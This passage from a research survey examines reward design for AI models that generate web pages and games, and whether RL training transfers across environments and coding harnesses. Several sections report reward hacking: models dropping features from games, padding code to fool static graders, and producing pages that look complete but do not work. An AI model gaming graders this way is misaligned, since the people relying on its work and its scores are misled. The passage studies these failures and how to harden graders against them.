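Human annotators ran the code for 100 tasks. They preferred the full system's page on 50 and the original model's on 20, and saw no difference on 30. About 40% of the gain in visual score depended on having the judge available after training.

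Training on screenshot scores alone slightly lowered the share of unit tests passed, but it raised that share for a Llama model from 57.5% to 61.8%, so the drop is weak evidence that such training harms function. The larger problem is that ReLook never clicks on anything, so two pages that look the same provide the same visual evidence even if only one works.

### Pages that look finished but don't work

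WebGen-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether pages work. It has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, which GPT-4o wrote, according to *Asuka-Bench* (2026). Each test case specifies an operation and its expected result. An agent tries the operation in a browser and reports whether the result matched, answering yes (1 point), partly (0.5) or no (0). In one case, the agent twice clicked a recruitment site's "About Us" link, which would have looked fine in a screenshot, and nothing happened.

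Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to build websites with several pages. They considered having an agent explore each site during training but rejected it as too slow, costly and unreliable. Their reward for a site that renders is

reward = appearance score + 0.1 × no errors + 0.1 × reasoning format

GPT-4o scores appearance from 0 to 5 based on screenshots. The other two terms are each 1 or 0. One is 1 if the browser and server logs are free of errors, and the other is 1 if the model put its reasoning inside the required tags. After weighting, the error check contributes at most 0.1 of a possible 5.2 points. It also can't detect a button with no code attached, because clicking it produces no error.

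The trained model had the highest appearance score of the 16 models compared, 3.94, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.90. But only 29.2% of its functions worked, compared with 57.7% of Claude's. GPT-4o also judged appearance in this test, so the model may have learned GPT-4o's preferences.

Much of the improvement in function may have come from getting more pages to load. Between supervised training and the end of reinforcement learning, the share of sites that rendered rose from 30.7% to 95.9%, while functional success rose only from 20.1% to 29.2%. Giving the error check more weight didn't reliably help, and it tended to lower functional success when the format term had little weight. The check is also easier to pass for a page that does very little, because such a page has few chances to produce an error.

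Stronger models have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) tested six models and found a pronounced gap between how well their pages looked and how well they behaved. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which tests models on building interactive applications based on scientific papers, found that they reliably produced complete-looking pages that compiled, but struggled to make them respond coherently.

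Models can also exploit judges that don't use the page. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compared three graders for front-end code and reports that models trained against the two static ones wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript to raise their scores. With the third, which received records of the page in use, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

### Playing the game before grading it

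*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes WebCatalyst, a system that grades games by playing them. Its training prompts are Reddit posts about making browser games, rewritten as direct requests. For each prompt, the model being trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes five games, each as a single HTML file.

An agent opens each game in a browser and takes up to eight actions, such as clicking, typing, moving the mouse or holding down two keys. GPT-5.6 Terra is the model behind the agent and also acts as the judge. Before each action, the agent receives the current screen, the previous actions and part of the source code, which helps it work out the controls. The software pauses the game's clock while the agent chooses an action, so a slow reply doesn't make the player lose a life.

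The judge then compares the screens before and after each action. It scores the response and the new screen's appearance, and if the action failed, it records why. A failure is the agent's fault if the click missed its target, but probably a bug if the click was correctly placed and nothing happened. A game that clearly rejects an illegal move can still score well.

At the end of the session, the judge combines these notes into a score out of 100 without looking at the screenshots again. Reliable controls and fidelity to the request count for 20% each, and visual stability and aesthetics for 15% each. Clear feedback, legible game states and progress make up the rest. Serious faults cap the total. For example, a game whose Start button doesn't work can score at most 35.

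A separate comparison penalises poor appearance. Before training begins, GPT-5.5 writes a reference game for each request, and the agent plays it. The judge later compares the best-looking screenshot of the reference with the best-looking one of the new game. It gives a penalty from 0 to 100 for how much worse the new game looks, with no penalty if it looks as good or better. The reward is

r = (R − D) / 100

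where R is the score for the session and D is the penalty.

Suppose the request is for a tank game. One attempt has plain rectangles on an empty background, but every control works, so R is 80. Another has a detailed arena but one unreliable control, so R is 72. Comparison with the reference gives the plain game a penalty of 35 and the detailed one a penalty of 5. Their rewards are (80 − 35)/100 = 0.45 and (72 − 5)/100 = 0.67. The plain game has the higher session score, but the penalty puts the detailed game ahead.

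GRPO normally gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. WebCatalyst changes this by recording which JavaScript functions run during each successful action and finding the tokens that define them. If A is the attempt's advantage, each token gets the weight

w = 1 + 0.5 × sign(A) × 0.9^d

where d is the number of steps up the chain of function calls. The function doing the work has d = 0, the function that called it has d = 1, and so on. Tokens outside these functions have a weight of 1. The software then rescales the weights so that the average advantage stays the same.

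If A is +1 and a quarter of the tokens belong to functions with d = 0, those tokens start with a weight of 1.5 and the rest with 1. Dividing by the average weight, 1.125, gives final advantages of about 1.33 and 0.89. If A is −1, the final advantages are about −0.57 and −1.14, so working code in a bad game gets a smaller penalty. The system doesn't assign blame for failed actions, because the fault may lie in code that the model never wrote.

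### What each part repaired

The WebCatalyst team tested the components by adding them one at a time. The game scores are for 156 requests from the mini-games section of *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent uses each page before a judge scores its functionality and aesthetics. The total score is roughly the average of those two scores.

| Version | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Game aesthetics | Game functionality | Game total |
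|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Interaction judge alone | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| With references by the untrained model | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| With references by GPT-5.5 | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| With GPT-5.5 references and credit for executed code | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

Training with the interaction judge alone made the games work better but look much worse, and their total score fell. The team thinks the judge did not account for the visual decline, so the model could get a higher reward by simplifying its games and leaving features out.

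The weights alone might explain this, even if the judge saw everything. Aesthetics make up only 15% of the session score, so a ten-point loss there lowers the score by 1.5 points, while a ten-point gain in the reliability of the controls raises it by 2. A simpler game also has fewer controls that can fail in eight actions. If the weights are the main cause, giving aesthetics more weight might work as well as a reference screenshot, but the ablation doesn't include such a run. *CogEvol*'s reward for interactive pages gives 40% of the weight to visual quality and 30% to the results of a program that operates the controls.

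A developer who tracked only WebGen-Bench accuracy would have seen a gain of 3.4 points and no sign that appearance had declined. The benchmark includes tests of design, but many are simple checks that a dull page can pass, such as whether a site has a honeydew background and dark olive green components. The ordinary web pages may also have been less affected than the games. WebGen-Bench can measure appearance separately, and *WebGen-Agent* (2025) used GPT-4o to do so, but the WebCatalyst results include only accuracy.

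Adding a reference screenshot fixed the decline in appearance. The untrained model's own screenshots worked about as well as GPT-5.5's at first, so the fix didn't depend on copying a stronger model. Later in training, however, several scores fell with the model's own screenshots, while scores with GPT-5.5's remained fairly stable. The scores may have fallen because the penalty is zero once a game looks as good as the untrained model's, so it can't encourage further improvement.

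The team's claim that the references preserved the gains in function is only partly true. The interaction judge alone had raised game functionality by 4.4 points, but only 2.1 points of that gain remained with GPT-5.5's references. Credit for executed code more than made up for the lost 2.3 points.

That last component also raised aesthetics by 5.2 points, which is surprising because it gives no extra credit to CSS, the code that styles a page. JavaScript draws the graphics in many games, which could explain part of the gain. The runs may also have differed in length. The team reports that the model reached 56 to 57% on WebGen-Bench around step 30 with this component and around step 70 without it. The headline results come from step 40, so the 56.8% score without the component probably comes from a longer run. The clearest benefit of the component is therefore that the model learns faster.

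In another experiment, appearance improved while function declined. In *WebGrader*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with an agent that tested each website, then trained another version with a score for appearance added to the reward. The addition raised the appearance score from 3.15 to 3.43 out of 5, but on a separate set of 250 tasks with scripted browser tests, the share of tests passed fell from 33.9% to 29.3%. WebGen-Bench accuracy again didn't reflect the decline, rising slightly from 42.0% to 42.7%. The reward in both experiments included function and appearance, so including a quality in the reward isn't enough to prevent it from declining.

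### From games to ordinary web pages

The full WebCatalyst system trained on only 640 requests, mostly for games, yet its accuracy on the ordinary web pages in WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 56.9%, almost matching Claude Opus 4.7's 57.0%. Accuracy improved in every category of the benchmark. The system's score on mini-games rose by 6.5 points, but the two scales aren't comparable.

| WebGen-Bench category | Before training | After training mostly on games |
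|---|---|---|
| Presenting content | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| User interaction | 43.0 | 52.9 |
| Managing data | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Tests of function | 33.9 | 42.2 |
| Tests of displayed data | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Tests of design | 70.5 | 77.9 |

Training on a narrow set of tasks can therefore teach a model skills that are useful in other tasks. Games and ordinary pages both need code that responds to input, keeps track of the current state and updates the screen. Games are more demanding in all three respects, so a model that learns to write this code for games can probably also write it for a booking form. The untrained model's pages already all loaded, so the gain can't come from learning to produce pages that load, as much of WebGen-R1's gain may have. Tasks that share less code might not show the same effect, and separate evidence is needed on whether skills transfer between environments for tool-using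 agents.

The result doesn't show that games are better training material than web pages. Testing that would require another run with 640 requests for ordinary pages and the same grader. The grader may matter more than the subject, since training on the same games with the interaction judge alone raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. The training and test tasks also both required a single self-contained HTML file, so performance on projects with many files might improve less.

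Reinforcement learning may also have mainly brought out abilities the model already had. When the untrained model revised its games twice using the judge's feedback, its total score reached 75.2, almost the same as the trained model's 75.3 on the first attempt. Liu and colleagues found something similar with charts. But training did more for the games than save two rounds of feedback, because the trained model reached 76.9 after three revisions, while the untrained model's best was 75.2.

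All these results come from one base model. The final graders were also models, but not GPT-5.6 Terra, which supplied the training reward. Qwen2.5-VL-32B tested the web pages, Qwen3.8-27B played the games, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed the sessions. Using different graders makes it less likely that the gains reflect only GPT-5.6 Terra's preferences, but a weakness common to vision models could still affect every score. The comparison doesn't include public votes, which some front-end leaderboards use.

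To check its judges against people, the team had researchers play more than 70 games and pages without knowing which model had made them. The table compares the researchers' ratings with those of several graders and shows what happened when three of these graders supplied the training reward.

| Grader | Correlation with human ratings | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Game aesthetics | Game functionality |
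|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the source code | 0.07 | not used in training | not used in training | not used in training |
| Source code, screenshots and a checklist | 0.31 | not used in training | not used in training | not used in training |
| Interaction judge, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.61 | 49.2 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| Interaction judge, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.84 | 59.0 | 83.8 | 61.0 |
| Interaction judge, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

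Reading the code revealed almost nothing about what the games were like to play. With the weakest interaction judge, the original problem returned, as functionality rose by 6.3 points but aesthetics fell by 6.1. If this run also used reference screenshots, as the comparison implies, they don't help much when the judge is poor at comparing pictures. Of the two stronger judges, the one that agreed slightly better with people led to worse games but better web pages.

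Playing every game is also slow. Grading the 80 games in one training step took about 40 minutes and cost about $27, or $1,075 for the whole run. That is affordable for 40 steps, but a large lab might want thousands, which would cost much more.

### Keeping the grader from going stale

A grader can become less useful as the model improves, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, or nearly every attempt may earn the same high score. Jiang and colleagues did not update WebGen-R1's grader over 400 training steps. Instead, they had the model fill in a working website template, which limited what it could get wrong, and they rejected sites that broke the template's rules without sending them to the judge. WebCatalyst also used a fixed judge, and its reward was already levelling off after about 40 steps.

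WebGrader improves its grader before training starts. The grader lists the functions the site needs using only the request, not the model's code. It then writes and runs a browser script to test each function. A missing feature therefore counts as a failure, which should discourage a model from dropping features to make the rest work more reliably, as WebCatalyst's model apparently did.

To find the grader's mistakes, Chen and colleagues made hundreds of copies of 100 working web applications and planted one fault in each copy. In one copy, adding a record displayed a success message, but the table still had four rows. A grader that relied on the message would pass it. Claude Opus 4.8 analyzed the grader's errors and proposed changes to the grader's instructions, such as recording the page before and after each action. The team kept a change only if it improved results on a separate set of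 applications without breaking cases that the grader already handled correctly.

After three rounds, the grader detected 136 of 160 faults in a final test set, up from 104, and accepted 19 of 20 sound applications, up from 16. The team then froze it and used this reward:

reward = 0.7 × 5 × share of functions that work + 0.3 × appearance score

The appearance score runs from 0 to 5. If a site needs ten equally important functions, losing one function lowers the overall score by 0.35 points, slightly more than losing one point for appearance does.

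| Grader used in training | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Appearance (out of 5) | Separate browser tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script plus appearance score | 44.1% | 3.46 | 33.5% |
| Improved script plus appearance score | 52.0% | 3.48 | 39.9% |

Training with the improved grader made the model's output function better without hurting its appearance. The gain on the separate browser tests is the strongest evidence, because Chen and colleagues didn't design those tests.

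Freezing the grader keeps scores comparable throughout a run but leaves its remaining weaknesses uncorrected. WebGrader's final version still missed 15% of the planted faults, and a model that produced such faults would keep earning credit for them. Chen and colleagues planted ordinary programming mistakes, which may not resemble the exploits a model discovers during training. Their run lasted only 100 updates, so it was a weak test of whether the grader would stay reliable during training.

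Repairing the rules after each exploit, as the CogEvol team did for slides, targets the exploits that actually occur, but only after they have affected training. A developer could combine the two approaches by freezing the grader during each run, then adding that run's exploits to the planted faults before the next run. WebGrader's method would allow this, but Chen and colleagues tested only one cycle.

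## Does training in one environment carry over to others?

WebCatalyst's model trained mostly on games and also got better at ordinary web pages, but both tasks required the same kind of file. To see how far such gains reach, a researcher can use the opening section's checks for overfitting and compare a model's gain on new tasks from its training environment with its gains in a different harness and on unrelated tasks. If the model gains 20 points on the new tasks, 15 in the other harness and 2 on unrelated tasks, most of what it learned works with other tools but little of it helps with other problems. If its score on unrelated tasks falls, training has made the model worse at something it could do before. Few experiments measure all three gains, so most provide only part of this evidence.

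### Thousands of small environments from coding problems

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalises poorly. Its system, CodeGym, turns programming exercises into about 13,000 small environments in which a model calls tools instead of writing code.

A language model takes an exercise with its solution and rewrites the reusable parts of the solution as tools. In one exercise, the task is to find the number closest to K in a sorted list. The model in training gets one tool that reveals K and the length of the list, another that reveals the number at a chosen position, and a third that submits an answer. It never sees the whole list. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K is 8, it might look up the middle number, check the smaller ones and submit 9. The reward is 1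 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

The conversion can produce environments that crash or that no sequence of tool calls can solve. Du and colleagues therefore had a language model write ten programs that tried to solve each environment with its tools, and kept the environment only if at least one program passed every test. They also required at least four tools and between 10 and 256 tool calls, and dropped tasks that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than once in four attempts. More than 80,000 tasks remained.

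Du and colleagues used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. They then evaluated the models on six outside tests, including τ-bench, in which the model serves a simulated airline or shop customer; ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text; and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

| Model | τ-bench, airline | τ-bench, retail | ALFWorld | ZebraLogic | Average of six tests |
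|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 17.3 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 43.6 → 51.3 | 11.3 → 12.6 | 24.2 → 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6 → 21.3 | 32.0 → 39.2 | 59.2 → 72.8 | 19.6 → 22.3 | 35.9 → 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.8 → 31.2 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 24.2 → 29.0 | 42.3 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.2 → 31.2 | 49.2 → 57.0 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 27.6 → 31.5 | 46.2 → 50.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 → 43.2 | 37.7 → 43.0 | 62.4 → 64.4 | 79.9 → 76.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |

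Every model improved on average on tasks outside CodeGym, although QwQ-32B got slightly worse at logic puzzles. These gains were small compared with those within CodeGym. On CodeGym environments held out of training, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 30.1 to 81.0, about seven times its average gain elsewhere.

Du and colleagues did not train a model on only a handful of environments for comparison, so their results show that varied training transfers, but not that variety is the reason. They cite earlier work for that premise. Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason either. When they fine-tuned the same 32B model on a stronger model's successful attempts at CodeGym tasks, its average on outside tasks reached 47.9, close to the 49.6 reached with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the solution programs' tool calls lowered the average to 41.3.

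### Training in a single environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested the premise directly by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then evaluating each trained model in all five. Besides ALFWorld, the environments were WebShop (finding a product in a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making Minecraft items) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). These are the larger model's scores.

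| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in others. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3. The premise that training carries over poorly to other environments is therefore about right, if "poorly" means a small gain rather than none, since 15 of the larger model's 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose. Skill carried over easily between tasks within one environment. For example, training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the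 hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Training on SearchQA plausibly helped the model in WebShop because it learned to write better search queries, which also helped it find products. Xi and colleagues explain the worst loss by noting that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. They say the model came to depend on the list and did badly in WebShop without one. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

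In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta got a less encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (simulated laboratory work). When they started from a version that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, training in any one of the four lowered success in the other three. For example, WebShop training raised success on WebShop by 28.7 points but cut it from 21.9% to 17.0% on ALFWorld, from 14.1% to 9.0% on Sokoban and from 18.0% to 13.8% on SciWorld.

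The model's starting point probably explains part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. The untrained Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first had to teach it those tasks through fine-tuning, and recently taught skills may be easier to lose. The choice of fine-tuning tasks also mattered. The examples covered ALFWorld, and the fine-tuned model later lost much less on ALFWorld than a version without fine-tuning, which fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. On Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover, the fine-tuned model lost five points while the other version held steady.

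Liu and colleagues noticed that models lost less performance in other environments when the training environment had long descriptions to read and required long plans. Realism mattered little, since training on Sokoban did less damage than training on ALFWorld's household chores. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, so they tested it by changing one property. In half the rollouts, they added irrelevant text to what the model read, such as a shopping page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room. With the added text, the model trained in WebShop scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, higher than before training. Its Sokoban and SciWorld scores also improved, to 11.8% and 15.5%, but stayed below their starting points.

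### Coding models in an unfamiliar harness

A coding model can also have to do familiar tasks with unfamiliar tools. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode give a model structured tools, while mini-swe-agent offers little more than a command line. Two of the models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on rollouts recorded in OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with the gain over its base model in brackets.

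| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |

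Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise how far scores fall when a model is moved to a different harness. The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, but its base model also scored 11 points lower, so only about 18 points of the gain from fine-tuning were specific to OpenHands. The fine-tuned models still beat their base models in 15 of the 16 cases. In the exception, OpenCode could not parse SWE-Lego's tool calls, which is a format mismatch rather than a loss of coding skill. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in the harness it was trained in.

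Thangarajah and colleagues favor the explanation that models absorb a harness's planning habits. They fine-tuned a model on 576 successful Claude Code rollouts that began with a written plan. In tests with no written plan beforehand, the model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. Training on rollouts with plans therefore doesn't seem to have removed the model's dependence on the harness.

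All of these models learned by imitation. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, and its design is cleaner because every run uses the same tasks and recipe and only the harness changes.

| Training of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| In all three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

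Training in ZeroClaw raised the score there by 13.5 points, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the other two harnesses. The relative gains were closer, at 42%, 29% and 38%. When training included Codex (last row), the Codex score nearly doubled, so much of the earlier weakness there must have come from the harness. Training in more than one harness also didn't lower the ZeroClaw score.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem that Kuaishou's coding team ran into, "context-structure overfitting", in which a model depends on the order in which its training harness arranges the conversation history. The team therefore also trained in several harnesses, with different formats for tool calls and some that shorten or rearrange the history. This may not have been enough. *LEGO-RL* (2026) tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev on SWE-bench Verified and found that it beat the untuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B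 by 3.4 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 0.4 in OpenHands. On 500 tasks, those gaps are 17 tasks and 2 tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two results.

Training without an agent harness can also help a model work as an agent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on code repair, with the relevant files supplied to the model, made it better at fixing bugs as an agent.

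### From bug fixing to other coding work

Coding models handle a change of tools better than a change of task. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven public models tuned for SWE-bench on other work in Django, the source of 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one, each in a single reply. The study also used LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are less like those in SWE-bench.

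The tuned models did worse than their base models in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. OpenHands LM 32B had gained 30.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on repairing Django functions, the task closest to its speciality. It sometimes did not follow the requested format, so that drop overstates its loss of skill. Skywork-SWE mostly followed the format and still lost 5.6 points on repair. Writing missing functions was the only task on which six of the seven models improved.

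DeepSWE-Preview was the overall exception. It improved on all three Django tasks, by 0.3, 0.8 and 4.5 points, and lost 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Its developers used reinforcement learning alone, while most of the other models were trained to imitate recorded rollouts. But it also had a different base model, so this single case can't show that the training method made the difference.

A larger experiment from Surge AI, a company that builds training data, had similar results. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. A rollout that passed 3 of 12 checks and broke nothing scored 0.25.

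| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | like the training harness | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | like the training harness | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | unfamiliar | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | like the training harness | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | like the training harness | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (whole systems) | unfamiliar | 5.0% | 25.0% |

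The model improved least on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format and harness are closest to those used in training. If it had overfitted to that format, it should have improved most there. Four of the benchmarks also appeared after Mehta and colleagues had collected their tasks. The evidence on harnesses is weaker, because SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before training and five after, and the starting score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from another organisation's runs.

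The table covers only agentic coding, so the experiment can't show whether the model lost skills of the kind Shibaev and colleagues measured. The two studies are compatible, because careful training on varied, demanding tasks can improve a model across long coding jobs, while tuning a small model to imitate one kind of job can make it worse at related ones. Transfer from less similar tasks also seems possible. Mehta and colleagues mention that in their group's earlier experiment, training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

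### More tasks, varied worlds or one well-chosen weakness

Developers who want an agent with broader skills can train it on more tasks. *WebGym* (2026) has nearly 300,000 tasks for agents that browse real websites. Reinforcement learning on them raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites not used in training. This is good evidence of transfer to new sites, but not to other kinds of work, because the agent used the same browser actions throughout.

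*AutoEnv* (2025) generates environments with different rules, observations and rewards for about $4 each. It uses 36 of them to compare ways of improving an agent, mostly by revising its prompt or code. Any single method helped less as the number of environments grew, and choosing a method for each environment worked better. These results are a reason not to expect one method to suit every environment, but they are little evidence of how reinforcement learning across all 36 would change a model's weights.

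Microsoft took the opposite approach and built environments around a known failure. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues found that their web agent could search a booking site and open the right listing, but then got stuck on the date picker. They built 100 web pages with date pickers of six basic types, and 200 pages with nested search filters. The pages had many visual styles, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising one layout. The grader reads the application's database or checks the filtered results instead of relying on a screenshot.

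| Supervised training of a 9-billion-parameter model | Unfamiliar date pickers | Unfamiliar filter panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| On date pickers only | not given here | 82.1% |
| On filters only | 50.7% | not given here |
| On both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

The skill carried over to new types of control, and the model trained on both filters and date pickers rose from 29.5% to 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites. Practice on filters alone produced about 70% of the gain on date pickers, and practice on date pickers alone produced nearly 90% of the gain on filters. Pandya and colleagues credit practice on the exact weakness, but most of the benefit may have come from learning to operate a web page patiently, which other environments could perhaps teach as well.

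The quality of an environment mattered too. For two websites, Pandya and colleagues built a simple imitation with short, self-contained tasks and a deeper one in which early choices affected later steps. On the real Allrecipes site, the model scored 80% before training, 75% after training in the simple version and 85% after training in the deeper one. On Hugging Face's site, its score stayed at 48% after the simple version and rose to 65% after the deeper one. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes is about two tasks, and the gain on Hugging Face is the more reliable result. These experiments used supervised training on GPT-5.4's successful rollouts. In a separate run, reinforcement learning in five of the full applications raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

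### What GLM-5's final stage repairs

Large developers rarely train a model in only one environment. GLM-5 was trained with reinforcement learning first for reasoning, then for agent tasks such as repository repair, and then for general use. Its developers found that training for one objective after another could weaken abilities from earlier stages, so they added a final stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation.

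The team kept the finished model from each earlier stage as a teacher. In the final stage, the current model answers prompts drawn from those stages, and the matching teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. This replaces the grader:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −0.69. The model gets a separate signal for every token, and it trains on its own answers, including its mistakes, instead of copying text it would never have written.

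The need for such a stage shows that narrow optimisation can do harm even inside a broad training run, though not how much. A released model's scores may not show the harm, because the developer has repaired it. The repair reaches only the abilities that the prompts cover. If no earlier stage practised an ability, there is no teacher to preserve it, much as there were no examples to preserve Sokoban performance in the Meta experiment.

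Training in all environments at once avoids having to choose an order. Xi and colleagues compared this with training in their five environments one after another and found similar final scores, though the model trained in sequence forgot some of ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way. When a model trained in just two environments in sequence, it kept the skills it had practised in the first. For example, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3 after it went on to train in TextCraft. It retained less of its gains in environments where it had not trained. Training in TextCraft raised the WebShop score of a model that had never trained in WebShop to 38.3, but subsequent training in BabyAI reduced it to 23.0.

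### New ability or greater reliability

In the 2025 paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues trained models on tasks such as a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. They then changed the rules, for instance by making the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 each. Reinforcement learning improved the models' performance under the new rules, while training them to imitate solutions made it worse.

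Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave each model many attempts at the same problem. Trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. Given 256 attempts, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

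The papers are compatible, because a model can become more reliable at something it could already do, and can stay more reliable when the rules change. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) disputed the stronger reading of Yue and colleagues' result, which is that reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything new. After much longer training on more varied problems, its model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

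Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code and concluded that it learned "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge of programming. Before training, the model usually came close to completing long coding jobs, and its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it built almost everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137.

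Small gains in reliability can look like a new ability when a task has many parts. If a model meets each of 100 independent requirements 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task in about one attempt in 170. At 99%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The same thing may have happened on Terminal-Bench 4, where the model went from solving none of 66 tasks to solving five. It had only one attempt at each task, so the results don't show whether the untrained model could have solved those five with more attempts. Testing this with 200 attempts at each of the five would take 1,000 rollouts, while the training used nearly 14,000.

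## What labs choose to train, and the uneven profiles of released models

Surge AI sells tasks written by experts to AI labs, and its researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on such tasks. Barber and Denain describe this market based on calls with nine people and written answers from nine more, who worked at environment startups, leading labs and smaller developers.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

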